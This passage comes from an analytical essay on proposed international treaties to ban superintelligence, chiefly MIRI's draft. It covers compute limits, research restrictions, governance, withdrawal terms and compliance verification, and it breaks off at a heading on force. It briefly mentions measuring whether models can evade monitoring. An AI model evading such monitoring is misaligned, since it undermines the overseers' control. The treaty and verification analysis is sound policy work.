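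Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point for regulation when it backed SB 53, a Californian AI bill. McCandlish now says a threshold at that level can miss capable models, and that relying on it left the Hugging Face hack outside regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOP instead. It expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most rivals because it believes its training is more efficient.

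The MIRI limit is a hundred times lower than 10^26, so it would probably have stopped these models too. But the gap is smaller than people had assumed. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used at most a hundred times as much compute as the treaty would allow. Better algorithms would close a hundredfold gap in 4.2 years if they cut the compute needed to a third each year, or in 2.6 years if they cut it to a sixth.

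*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on checking compute, and noted that the figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more compute.

Nesov's point is fair, but a frontier model that needs only 10^26 FLOP does make hiding easier. A site with ten thousand H100s, roughly the smallest that Scher and colleagues are fairly confident of finding, could perform that many operations in about four months at peak speed, or eight at half speed. A thousand chips could complete a 10^25 run in the same time, and they are unsure of finding a site that small. The disclosure doesn't make compute limits useless, since even efficient frontier training takes thousands of chips, but it suggests that negotiators should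 base the limits on figures that developers have to declare, because the public estimates were wrong.

### A compute cap without a research ban

Miotti's 2023 draft uses the same limit of 10^24 FLOP but is stricter about existing models. It bans developing, possessing, using and transferring systems above the limit, so many current chatbots would have to be shut down. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers and users would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits. States would report their large concentrations of chips and meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit.

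The draft does not restrict research, so those reviews would have to offset every improvement in algorithms. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, states would have to lower the limit from 10^24 to about 5 × 10^21 FLOP within three years to keep it equally strict. The new limit would be half the size of the largest runs that the MIRI draft initially leaves unsupervised. The draft's separate ban on human-level AI and ASI would not solve this problem, because it gives inspectors no test to apply while a system is in training.

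The treaty also has a technical loophole because it defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, while developers now do most of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. A company could argue that an enormous training run used hardly any FLOP as the treaty defines it. The MIRI draft avoids this by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations in the format used, whichever is higher.

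### Limits on what a model can do

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities, but they limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposes a partial way round this (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would compare models by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, and agree on "common limits". They would promise not to take a model's perplexity below each limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. This would be a voluntary arrangement between companies, but a treaty could use the same measure. Better algorithms would not weaken such a limit, because an efficient developer would only reach it sooner. Developers can also forecast a model's perplexity and track it during training, so they could stop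 before crossing the limit.

But perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This makes Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit on perplexity per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). A treaty would need a common scoring method and a test text that no developer had used in training.

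Perplexity after pre-training also does not measure much of what makes a model capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to the proposal, Kaplan (2026) notes that this score does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pre-training score but got 130, 133 and 140 points on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training score than OpenAI's o3 but got 137 points on the index, compared with 149 for o3. A treaty that limited only pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns could bring safety risks.

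The measure can also change without a matching change in capabilities. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Progress on capability tests did not speed up to match, and researchers disagree about why. Anthropic prefers to combine tests of finished models with measures of whether they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors. This approach suits a regulator who can make judgements, but two rival governments could argue for months about whether a model had crossed a limit defined this way.

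### A ban on automated AI research

A narrower treaty could allow large training runs but forbid AI systems from doing the research that produces better AI, which would target the feedback loop that many people fear most. Programmers already use AI constantly, so the treaty would have to define when a coding assistant becomes an automated researcher. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes some of the necessary measurements: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

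Even with good data, experts disagree about how much difference AI makes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, because the company would also have expanded the compute it uses for experiments. The post uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI multiplied research labour by ten, progress would speed up about 3.5 times with fixed compute, but ten times if compute also grew tenfold. Tadepalli concludes that regulators should restrict research compute. Inspectors would also not have to decide which ideas came from a person. But human researchers could still train ever larger models and reach ASI more slowly.

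The MIRI draft has no separate rule on automated research. Its research restrictions apply whether a person or a machine does the work, but checking what a finished model is working on is much harder than checking whether a new one is in training. In August 2025 its drafters thought this difficulty was manageable, because existing models did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of ASI much. Even Tadepalli's lower estimate makes that judgement look out of date. The drafters say that once an AI can substantially automate AI development, a treaty has to control how people run models as well as how they train them. A treaty signed now would probably need those more invasive controls.

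### Should a treaty restrict research?

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research that would significantly improve general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the compute it needs. It also covers methods for training outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI-relevant chips, and faster or more efficient chip designs. The technical body would classify each kind of restricted work as controlled or prohibited. States would have to monitor controlled research and could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on a specific application, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities towards ASI. The book's version is much broader, covering any improvement to frontier methods and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

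Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for doing it here. First, research steadily weakens the limits. Second, it can produce sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Third, someone might find a different route to AI that needs far fewer chips, and the chip rules would then be little help.

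These are good reasons if one accepts the aim. Without limits on research, the treaty would stop working once researchers made enough progress. The drafters also hope that the restriction will do negligible damage outside AI, which is harder to believe. Google researchers introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper about machine translation, the kind of specific application that the draft encourages. An official reading the proposal in advance would have had little reason to object. If the technical body restricts only research that looks dangerous, it will probably miss the next advance of this kind. To catch it, the body would have to restrict a lot of work that looks harmless.

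The chip provisions also reach beyond AI, because some of the same manufacturing processes make smartphone chips. Article VIII has no exemption for safety research, even though the ban is supposed to give that research more time. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful, so an official could reasonably class the technique as a capability improvement. Negotiators could fix this with a licensed programme for safety work, but someone would still have to judge every project.

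Controls of this sort have precedents. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, no matter who produced it, though it is unsettled whether American free-speech law permits this. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. But the nuclear rules protected knowledge that governments largely held already, and the Asilomar rules were voluntary. AI researchers have published their methods openly for years, and many work for companies that would lose money by stopping.

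The treaty could also give governments new means of repression. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers. But they argue that the present course is worse, because if a private company builds an ASI that obeys it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little to stop them from keeping power permanently. They add that democracies already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear publications, and that narrow powers, transparency and multilateral control could limit abuse.

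The comparison with a company that controls an ASI is weakened by its assumption that somebody learns to control one, which MIRI thinks is unlikely with present methods. Someone who shares MIRI's pessimism can reply more simply that surveillance is better than extinction. Someone who doesn't will want to know what would protect a researcher in a country that already jails its critics, and the MIRI draft offers little protection. It allows interviews with researchers who have worked on restricted topics, and monitoring of their employment. The book's version would also have tracked their whereabouts. Under the MIRI draft, a researcher's home state may oversee the interviews to ensure there is no misconduct. This protects the researcher in a country with independent courts, but in a dictatorship it could mean that a government official is listening when a foreign inspector asks whether the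 government has a secret AI project.

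## Who would run the agreement, who could join, and when would it end?

A treaty that limits training, chips and research needs officials to apply the limits and governments to decide when to change them. The two published versions of MIRI's text give this work to very different bodies. In the MIRI draft, an Executive Council governs the agreement, and its only members at first are the United States and China. A technical body under the Council tracks chips, reviews training runs and maintains the research rules. The Council appoints that body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them.

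*Article III* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets up a more conventional organisation, the International Superintelligence Agency. All parties meet at least once a year in a conference, where each has one vote. The conference sets overall policy and elects ten members of a fifteen-seat council. The other five seats belong to Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States, the permanent members of the UN Security Council, but without the veto they have there.

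| | MIRI draft | Book's version |
|---|---|---|
| Council | United States and China at first | Five permanent and ten elected members |
| Ordinary council decisions | All members must agree | Majority vote |
| Who pays the regular budget | Council members | All parties, on a scale based on UN dues |
| Formal amendments | All council members must agree | No party may object |

Scher and colleagues kept their Council small so that it could act quickly. Its two members, the United States and China, don't have to consult anyone else when they agree, and neither has to accept a decision it opposes. That may be the only arrangement either would join. But a council of two cannot break a tie. A challenge inspection, for example, needs consensus, so each country could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three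 quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it.

Under the book's version, a majority could send inspectors to an American site over American objections. It could also tighten the limits on American companies, even if most of the states voting for this had no frontier developer. An administration that rejects all international control of AI would find this very hard to accept.

The MIRI draft disadvantages smaller states, which take on the same obligations as everyone else but have no vote. The Council can invite them to its debates or add them as members, and they pay nothing towards the regular budget. The Netherlands would need the Council's permission for each sale of ASML's lithography machines but would have no seat on it. The book's version would give the country a vote in the conference and a chance of election to the council. A vote matters because the treaty relies on national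 police and regulators, and a government that had no say in a rule has less reason to spend money enforcing it.

### Who could join?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. An agreement could therefore begin with these two countries, but others would have to join quickly.

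Negotiating a universal treaty from the start would avoid this gap and give every state a say. It would also take longer, and any state whose signature was essential could demand concessions. The MIRI draft instead begins with the two powers and pressures states that stay out by denying them AI chips. Abecassis, one of the drafters, describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition, like those former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

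The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also restricted trade with countries outside the agreement, and every UN member eventually joined. Denying AI chips to outsiders could create similar pressure to join while a few countries control the supply. It would put much less pressure on China, which makes its own AI chips, so such a coalition needs China as a member.

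Some governments might still refuse to join. On the book's website, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that no leader who understood the danger would want to race. It says a leader who saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone might take the gamble, but that the real odds are far worse. It predicts that a coalition of major powers would deter anyone who disagreed. This argument depends on the major powers sharing that view of the odds, because otherwise they would not form the coalition.

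*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* focuses on countries that cannot win a race to ASI or stop the superpowers on their own. Their default strategy, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", is to ally with a superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty after it wins. The paper proposes that they instead form a coalition to deter everyone, including the superpowers, from building ASI. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all make things that AI chip production depends on, so such a coalition would have some economic leverage. It is much harder to see how the coalition would stop a superpower that already had enough chips.

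The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a different two-power plan. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the deal would later include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check that it did. Governments would give up less authority than under either MIRI text, but they would have no common body to settle what a rule means.

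### One treaty or several?

Scher and colleagues put everything into one text for illustration but expect real negotiators to divide it up. Nuclear law also developed in separate pieces. States set up the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it most of its present inspection work, and the two superpowers negotiated cuts to their own arsenals separately.

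Villalobos and Maas's *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* considers a more deliberate version of this, called a framework convention. States first agree on general aims and create a standing conference, then fill in the details through later treaties called protocols. This makes it easier for states to join while they still disagree about the specifics. It could also stop AI law from splitting into two rival systems, one led by the United States and its allies and the other by China with much of the Global South. And because multilateral treaties are hard to amend, a detailed text written in a hurry might lock in mistakes for decades.

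The drawback is that a protocol can take years to follow its convention. The UN climate convention entered into force in 1994, but its first protocol, the Kyoto Protocol, did not until 2005. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold every year, it would fall by a factor of about 177,000 (3^11) over eleven years. The ozone treaties were much faster, with the Montreal Protocol entering into force within four months of the Vienna Convention.

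Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid convention that would cover AI broadly but contain specific, verifiable obligations wherever states already agree, including prohibitions on some highly advanced systems. It would also list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. This is sensible, but it helps a superintelligence ban only if states agree to the ban at the start, and the declarations of autumn 2026 suggest that they would not. A ban left for a later protocol might come too late.

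The MIRI draft offers a third option, a path of six stages that its drafters call hypothetical. The first two stages consist of pledges, channels and notifications. In the third, the United States and China negotiate limits and test ways of checking each other's chips. The full agreement takes effect only in the fourth stage. In the fifth, the world works on making superintelligence safe, and in the sixth, the world builds it. Rivals have usually built up to arms control in a similar way. But Scher and colleagues warn that with every delay, chips spread further and secret facilities become more likely, so slow progress through the early stages could make the fourth unworkable.

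### How would the limits change?

Under the MIRI draft, the technical body proposes changes to the limits, and any Council member can veto them. In an emergency, the Director-General can act alone to change the limits and the permitted size of an unmonitored chip cluster, but the changes lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them. The book's version includes the same thirty-day emergency power, but its council decides by majority if it cannot reach consensus within 24 hours.

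Scher and colleagues think requiring consensus would protect the rules from short-term pressure to relax them. However, it would also make the rules just as hard to tighten. A fixed compute limit weakens as algorithms improve, so a deadlock favours whichever power wants looser limits.

Negotiators could fix this by having the limits fall on a schedule unless the Council agreed to stop the reductions. They could also borrow a rule from the Montreal Protocol, which lets a two-thirds majority tighten the controls on chemicals already covered, even for states that voted against.

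Changing the treaty's main articles requires a formal amendment. In the MIRI draft, an amendment takes effect for every party as soon as the Council's members agree to it. Other parties can suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council can ignore them. A party outside the Council, such as Brazil, could therefore acquire an obligation it had opposed, assuming its constitution allowed this. By contrast, an amendment to the Outer Space Treaty, reprinted in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, binds only the states that accept it.

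Under *Article XIV* of the book's version, by contrast, a single objection defeats an amendment. Any party may propose one, but a third of the parties must support considering it, which would mean 64 if there were 190 parties. If the council recommends the change, silence for 90 days counts as consent. These rules protect small states, but they would make a badly drafted article almost impossible to fix.

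### Leaving the agreement

A party can withdraw from the MIRI draft if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula taken from older arms treaties. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must remove its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment from its territory or permanently disable them. After it leaves, the treaty's enforcement measures can still be used against it if it tries to build ASI. The book's version has the same terms.

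Scher and colleagues found no close precedent for requiring a state to surrender its equipment when it withdraws. They want to avoid a repeat of the case of North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. But a government that leaves in order to build ASI needs its chips, so it has a strong reason to break the exit rules too. A government that leaves for another reason would lose the hardware that runs its existing AI services. The requirement is therefore most useful as a justification for other states to act.

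The drafters suggest that the United States and China could make the threat more credible by installing switches to permanently disable each other's clusters. Another option is hardware that stops working unless several parties keep renewing its licence. The AI Futures Project builds its plan around similar ideas. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, all computing capacity added since the deal began would be destroyed if the deal collapsed. Some American data centres might be in Mongolia and some Chinese ones in Canada, so that a rival could destroy them without starting a world war.

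The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks what the two governments would do before pressing the switch, and whether the plan amounts to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". This is a serious gap because a switch that works only once, at enormous cost, is a poor answer to a minor or doubtful breach. The MIRI draft at least has a procedure for resolving complaints first.

Even without withdrawing, a state could restart research in secret, and the longer a pause has lasted, the faster that research could go. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that pause when one is six months behind the other. Both keep adding chips, so their compute doubles every six months. In the model, quadrupling the compute used for research doubles its pace, so the pace at which each country could do research doubles every year. At the start of the pause, the country that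 is behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. Two years later it would need only 5.74 months, although the gap in capability is the same.

The leader needs time to notice and respond, so the countries must pay for more monitoring as the catch-up time shrinks. In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. If both countries also do safety research during the pause and can verify each other's work, cooperation lasts 25.5 months in the main example.

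Gan invented the payoffs for illustration, so none of these dates is a forecast. The more robust point is that a treaty that freezes capability but lets chips accumulate gives less warning every month. The AI Futures Project's pause would last five years, far longer than any of these figures. The MIRI draft's Council could slow the loss of warning time by capping chip production. Scrapping existing chips and factories would slow it much more, since rebuilding them might take a decade, but the drafters rejected this because they wanted people to keep using today's AI.

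### Permanent or conditional?

A permanent ban would suit people who think nobody should ever build ASI, however safe it looked. Companies would also have no end date to prepare for and no conditions for lifting the ban to exploit. But the world would forgo the benefits of ASI even if researchers learned to control it, and states would be less willing to sign.

The MIRI draft has no end date, though its restrictions are meant to be lifted once certain conditions are met. Its drafters suggest several, including years of demonstrated success in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), expert consensus that the methods would work on ASI, and a single AI project under global monitoring. They think this could take decades. None of these conditions appears in the treaty's articles, so the ban would legally last until every Council member agreed to change it.

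The AI Futures Project instead sets dates, which Gan summarises as a deal in 2029, a pause from 2035 with AI at about the level of top human experts, and a restart in 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* adds that companies would then have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) studies the choice in more detail, surveying treaties on nuclear weapons, missile defence, biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None of these treaties defines success and ends when states achieve it. Their terms for ending mostly cover states that want to leave early.

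Finke then grades seven ways of deciding when to relax a limit on training compute, using four criteria ranked by importance. The first is accuracy, which means that the condition for relaxing the limit tracks whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies try to game it. The second is sovereignty, or how much freedom the condition leaves each state. The third is verifiability, which means that everyone can tell whether states have met the condition. The fourth is precedent, or whether earlier treaties have used such a condition successfully.

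| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed period ends | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
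| Safety research and society's defences have improved | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body proposes conditions later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Some of these grades are debatable. Finke rates an absence of incidents as highly verifiable, but notes that it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused a particular harm. Someone who wanted to keep the ban could also cause incidents deliberately. Improved safety is the most accurate condition, but nobody has yet turned it into a test that rival governments would accept.

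Finke therefore recommends a first phase of five years, with the compute limit in force throughout. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to accept these conditions, which guards against an organisation that is too strict or too lax. If they couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The model is the Vienna Convention, which committed states to research on the ozone layer before they agreed on specific controls, but Finke puts the restrictions first because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion. Finke argues that a fixed phase would let states observe how safety research progresses under the limit, but gives no particular reason for choosing five years.

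Finke's treaty would also let states leave on four months' notice. Finke includes a withdrawal clause only because a country outside the treaty might obtain enough chips to catch up and start building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the building was finished. The MIRI drafters, who worry more about a party leaving to race towards superintelligence, want twelve months' notice.

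The two plans differ most in what happens when governments disagree. Finke's plan lets a state end the ban by refusing an extension, while the MIRI draft lets a Council member keep the ban in place by refusing a change. A known expiry date also lets companies stockpile chips and prepare large training runs for the day after. The Washington Naval Treaty shows the risk. Japan gave notice in 1934, the limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and the naval powers were soon building much larger battleships. Negotiators could keep Finke's organisation and five-year deadline but let the restrictions continue until the parties accept the organisation's conditions. Sceptical governments would then have to trust the others to let the ban end eventually.

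## How would states check compliance and answer a breach?

Governments that don't trust each other to end a ban as promised won't trust each other to obey it either, so a treaty needs verification, or ways for parties to check that the others comply. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide this work into finding existing chips, tracking new ones, and making sure that monitored chips do nothing forbidden. They expect the search for existing chips to fail first, because a violation needs fewer chips as algorithms improve, and a small site looks like any other building.

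### Finding chips

Governments would find most chips by requiring owners to report them and checking the reports against manufacturers' sales records, which needs no new technology. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has located the buildings for only 15% of the chips, but it relied on public sources and looked only for large sites. A government can require known owners to disclose the addresses.

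The other 4.5 million chips are more of a problem. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of them to China without naming an owner, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, mainly because the cooling equipment is visible. Below that size, investigators depend on paperwork, informants and police work. Scher and colleagues expect states to register clusters of 10,000 chips on the treaty's first day, clusters of 1,000 by day 10 and clusters of 100 by day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year. Article V of their treaty requires states to register all of these within 120 days. Even governments that tried to comply would therefore probably miss the deadline for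 the smallest clusters, and their rivals would struggle to tell whether they had missed it deliberately.

New chips are much easier to track than existing ones. In a talk given while MIRI was still drafting the treaty, Scher guessed that about three factories make the main processors for all AI chips (*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, 2025). If inspectors can track everything that leaves those factories, states need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty begins.

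### Monitoring what declared chips do

Once inspectors find the chips, they have to distinguish permitted work, such as running an old chatbot, from forbidden training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. These measures show that chips have not left the building, but not what the chips are computing.

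One way to limit what chips compute is to restrict the connections between groups of them. In a large training run, chips constantly send each other updates to the model, while a chatbot answering questions needs very little traffic between groups. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but allow very little data in or out of the group, which would make a training run across many groups very inefficient. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing equipment. However, researchers are getting better at training with slow connections, so the limit would need regular revision.

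Inspectors could also check the operator's records. The operator would log every job, and inspectors would rerun a sample to see whether the results match. If the log accounts for all the hours that the chips were available, no time remains for a secret training run. To protect trade secrets, inspectors would have to rerun the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, which states would first have to build.

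Other methods are at an earlier stage. Chips that report their own activity would need two to five years of development before they could resist tampering by a capable state, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster. The recording is evidence that the chips did some work, but inspectors would need further checks to decide whether the work was legal. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current supplied to one Nvidia H200 chip, taken to see whether the current matches the work that an operator has declared. It is unclear how well this would work in a data centre with thousands of chips.

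In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that compliance with rules on data-centre computation could not yet be verified, but could be after five years of serious effort. They made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers would learn to spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Still, even if governments had started work as soon as the report came out, five years of effort would have lasted until mid-2030.

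Under Article VII of the MIRI draft, if the technical body cannot get enough assurance about what chips are doing, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. A ban could therefore be verified even with immature monitoring methods, but it would be more expensive, because chips that could safely run medical software would sit idle. Article VII also allows less intrusive checks at military and intelligence sites. Armies would not accept the treaty otherwise, but these are the places where a rival would most expect to find a secret project.

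### Inspecting a suspected site

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to investigate a suspected breach. Under Article X of the MIRI draft, the host state must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's call. In the meantime, officials from other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Both the host and the requesting state must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than twenty inspections a year.

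Physical inspection is the most mature method, since anyone inside a data centre can see what it is. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. But inspectors who visit a data centre can learn little about what its chips were doing before they arrived.

The political record is worse than the technical one. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, and no state has ever requested one. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and argue that states hesitate to request inspections when the suspected state has a powerful protector. They suggest that anomalies in computing data should trigger inspections automatically,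 so that no government has to make an accusation. The MIRI draft would instead require consensus for inspections.

Recruiting inspectors would also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million.

### Researchers, whistleblowers and spies

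Chip monitoring does much less to enforce limits on research, because new ideas often need little hardware. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers could have used fewer than eight H100s to produce about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models. Eight H100s is half the size of the largest cluster the treaty leaves unmonitored. States would therefore have to monitor people as well.

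Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms for checking compliance. Governments could start straight away with interviews, whistleblower programmes, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from several employees of each laboratory. Other mechanisms need a lot of development, such as an AI system that reads a company's code and reports only signs of forbidden research to inspectors.

Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, which makes interviewing them more practical. An interviewer can compare a researcher's account with employment records and colleagues' accounts, but can't prove that the researcher has no secret project. *Article IX* of the book's version and the MIRI draft both add auditors who work full-time inside high-risk organisations. The United States has similarly stationed resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978.

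Criminal penalties would discourage many researchers. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate depends on people doing the research. Once AI systems can do most of it, a secret project would need chips and a copy of a capable model but hardly any scientists, so interviewing scientists would reveal much less.

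Whistleblowers are among the best sources on secret projects, since even a small project needs technicians and suppliers. The MIRI draft cancels any contract that forbids whistleblowers to report a breach, bans retaliation against them and their families, and requires other treaty parties to offer them asylum. Paying whistleblowers might also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and colleagues leave payments out of the draft because a government might see the offer as bribing its citizens to betray their country.

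States would also use their own spies and satellites. Parties to the MIRI draft would promise not to interfere with or hide things from one another's satellites and other remote surveillance. The United States and China would each run an independent verification effort and receive everything the technical body learns. In the data of Andersson Sundén and colleagues, promises of non-interference appear only in treaties between two states. However, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is open to all states but not yet in force, also contains one.

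Scher considers unknown data centres the hardest problem for verification, and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence are the most effective ways to detect covert projects. Intelligence agencies have decades of experience with this work, but if they refuse to reveal how they know something, other governments may not believe them.

### What verification requires of national law

None of these methods works unless officials have the legal power to use them. A treaty like the MIRI draft would need at least the following:

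| Method | What national law must provide |
|---|---|
| Finding chips | Owners must register their clusters and give notice before moving chips. Sellers must hand over sales records. |
| Monitoring declared chips | Operators must admit inspectors and instruments, keep logs, give access to training code and data, and switch chips off when ordered. |
| Challenge inspections | Officials can enter any suspected site within 24 hours, bring foreign inspectors and search departing vehicles. |
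| Checking research | Officials can interview researchers, place auditors in laboratories and punish forbidden work. |
| Whistleblowing | Informants have immunity from prosecution, lawsuits and dismissal, and foreign informants can get asylum. |
| National intelligence | Agencies may share secret information with the treaty's technical body. |
| All of these | Inspectors and officials who leak trade secrets or personal data face criminal penalties. |

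Article IX of the MIRI draft requires each country to give a domestic agency part of this work. The agency would stay in contact with researchers in fields close to the forbidden ones, explain the rules to them and impose penalties. It would also run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. The draft does not mention immunity for prompt and honest reports, but a statute should add it, because a scientist who accidentally discovers a forbidden method will hesitate to report it if that means confessing to a crime.

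Reporting duties also need penalties for lying. New Zealand's *Nuclear-Test-Ban Act 1999* makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly put a false or misleading statement in certain documents prepared under the Act. The maximum penalty is a year in prison or a fine of NZ$100,000. A fine of that size would not deter a company that spends billions on chips, so an AI statute would need to link fines to revenue or hold executives personally liable.

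Two of the powers in the table conflict with ordinary legal protections. Entry within 24 hours leaves inspectors little time to get a judge's approval, a particular problem under American search-warrant rules, while the British bill would create its own inspection powers. Interviews can conflict with the right to silence. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that prosecutors had violated a businessman's right to a fair trial by using answers that government inspectors had forced him to give. A legislature could still compel researchers to answer treaty inspectors if it barred prosecutors from using the answers against them.

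### From a complaint to sanctions

If monitoring turns up something suspicious, Article XI of the MIRI draft lets any party send a complaint to the suspected state, the Director-General and the Executive Council. The suspected state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation is inadequate, the complaining party can ask the Council to judge the matter or to order an inspection.

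If the Council finds a breach, it can require extra monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China can each block a finding against itself. For those two countries, the procedure is a structured negotiation that mainly gives them a few days to clear up a misunderstanding.

Five days is fast for diplomacy, but by the drafters' figures 10,000 H100s would pass the limit of 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day. The delay is tolerable because the limit includes a safety margin. The same chips would need months to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a complaint made in the first weeks would still leave time to act.

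Sanctions could include trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans, and each country would need statutes that let its government impose them. UN sanctions on North Korea, which in principle bind every UN member, show the limits of such measures. Most countries have complied to a considerable extent, but others have traded with North Korea anyway, and it has kept its nuclear weapons. Sanctions would be hard to sustain against the United States or China because so many economies depend on both.

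### The authorisation of force

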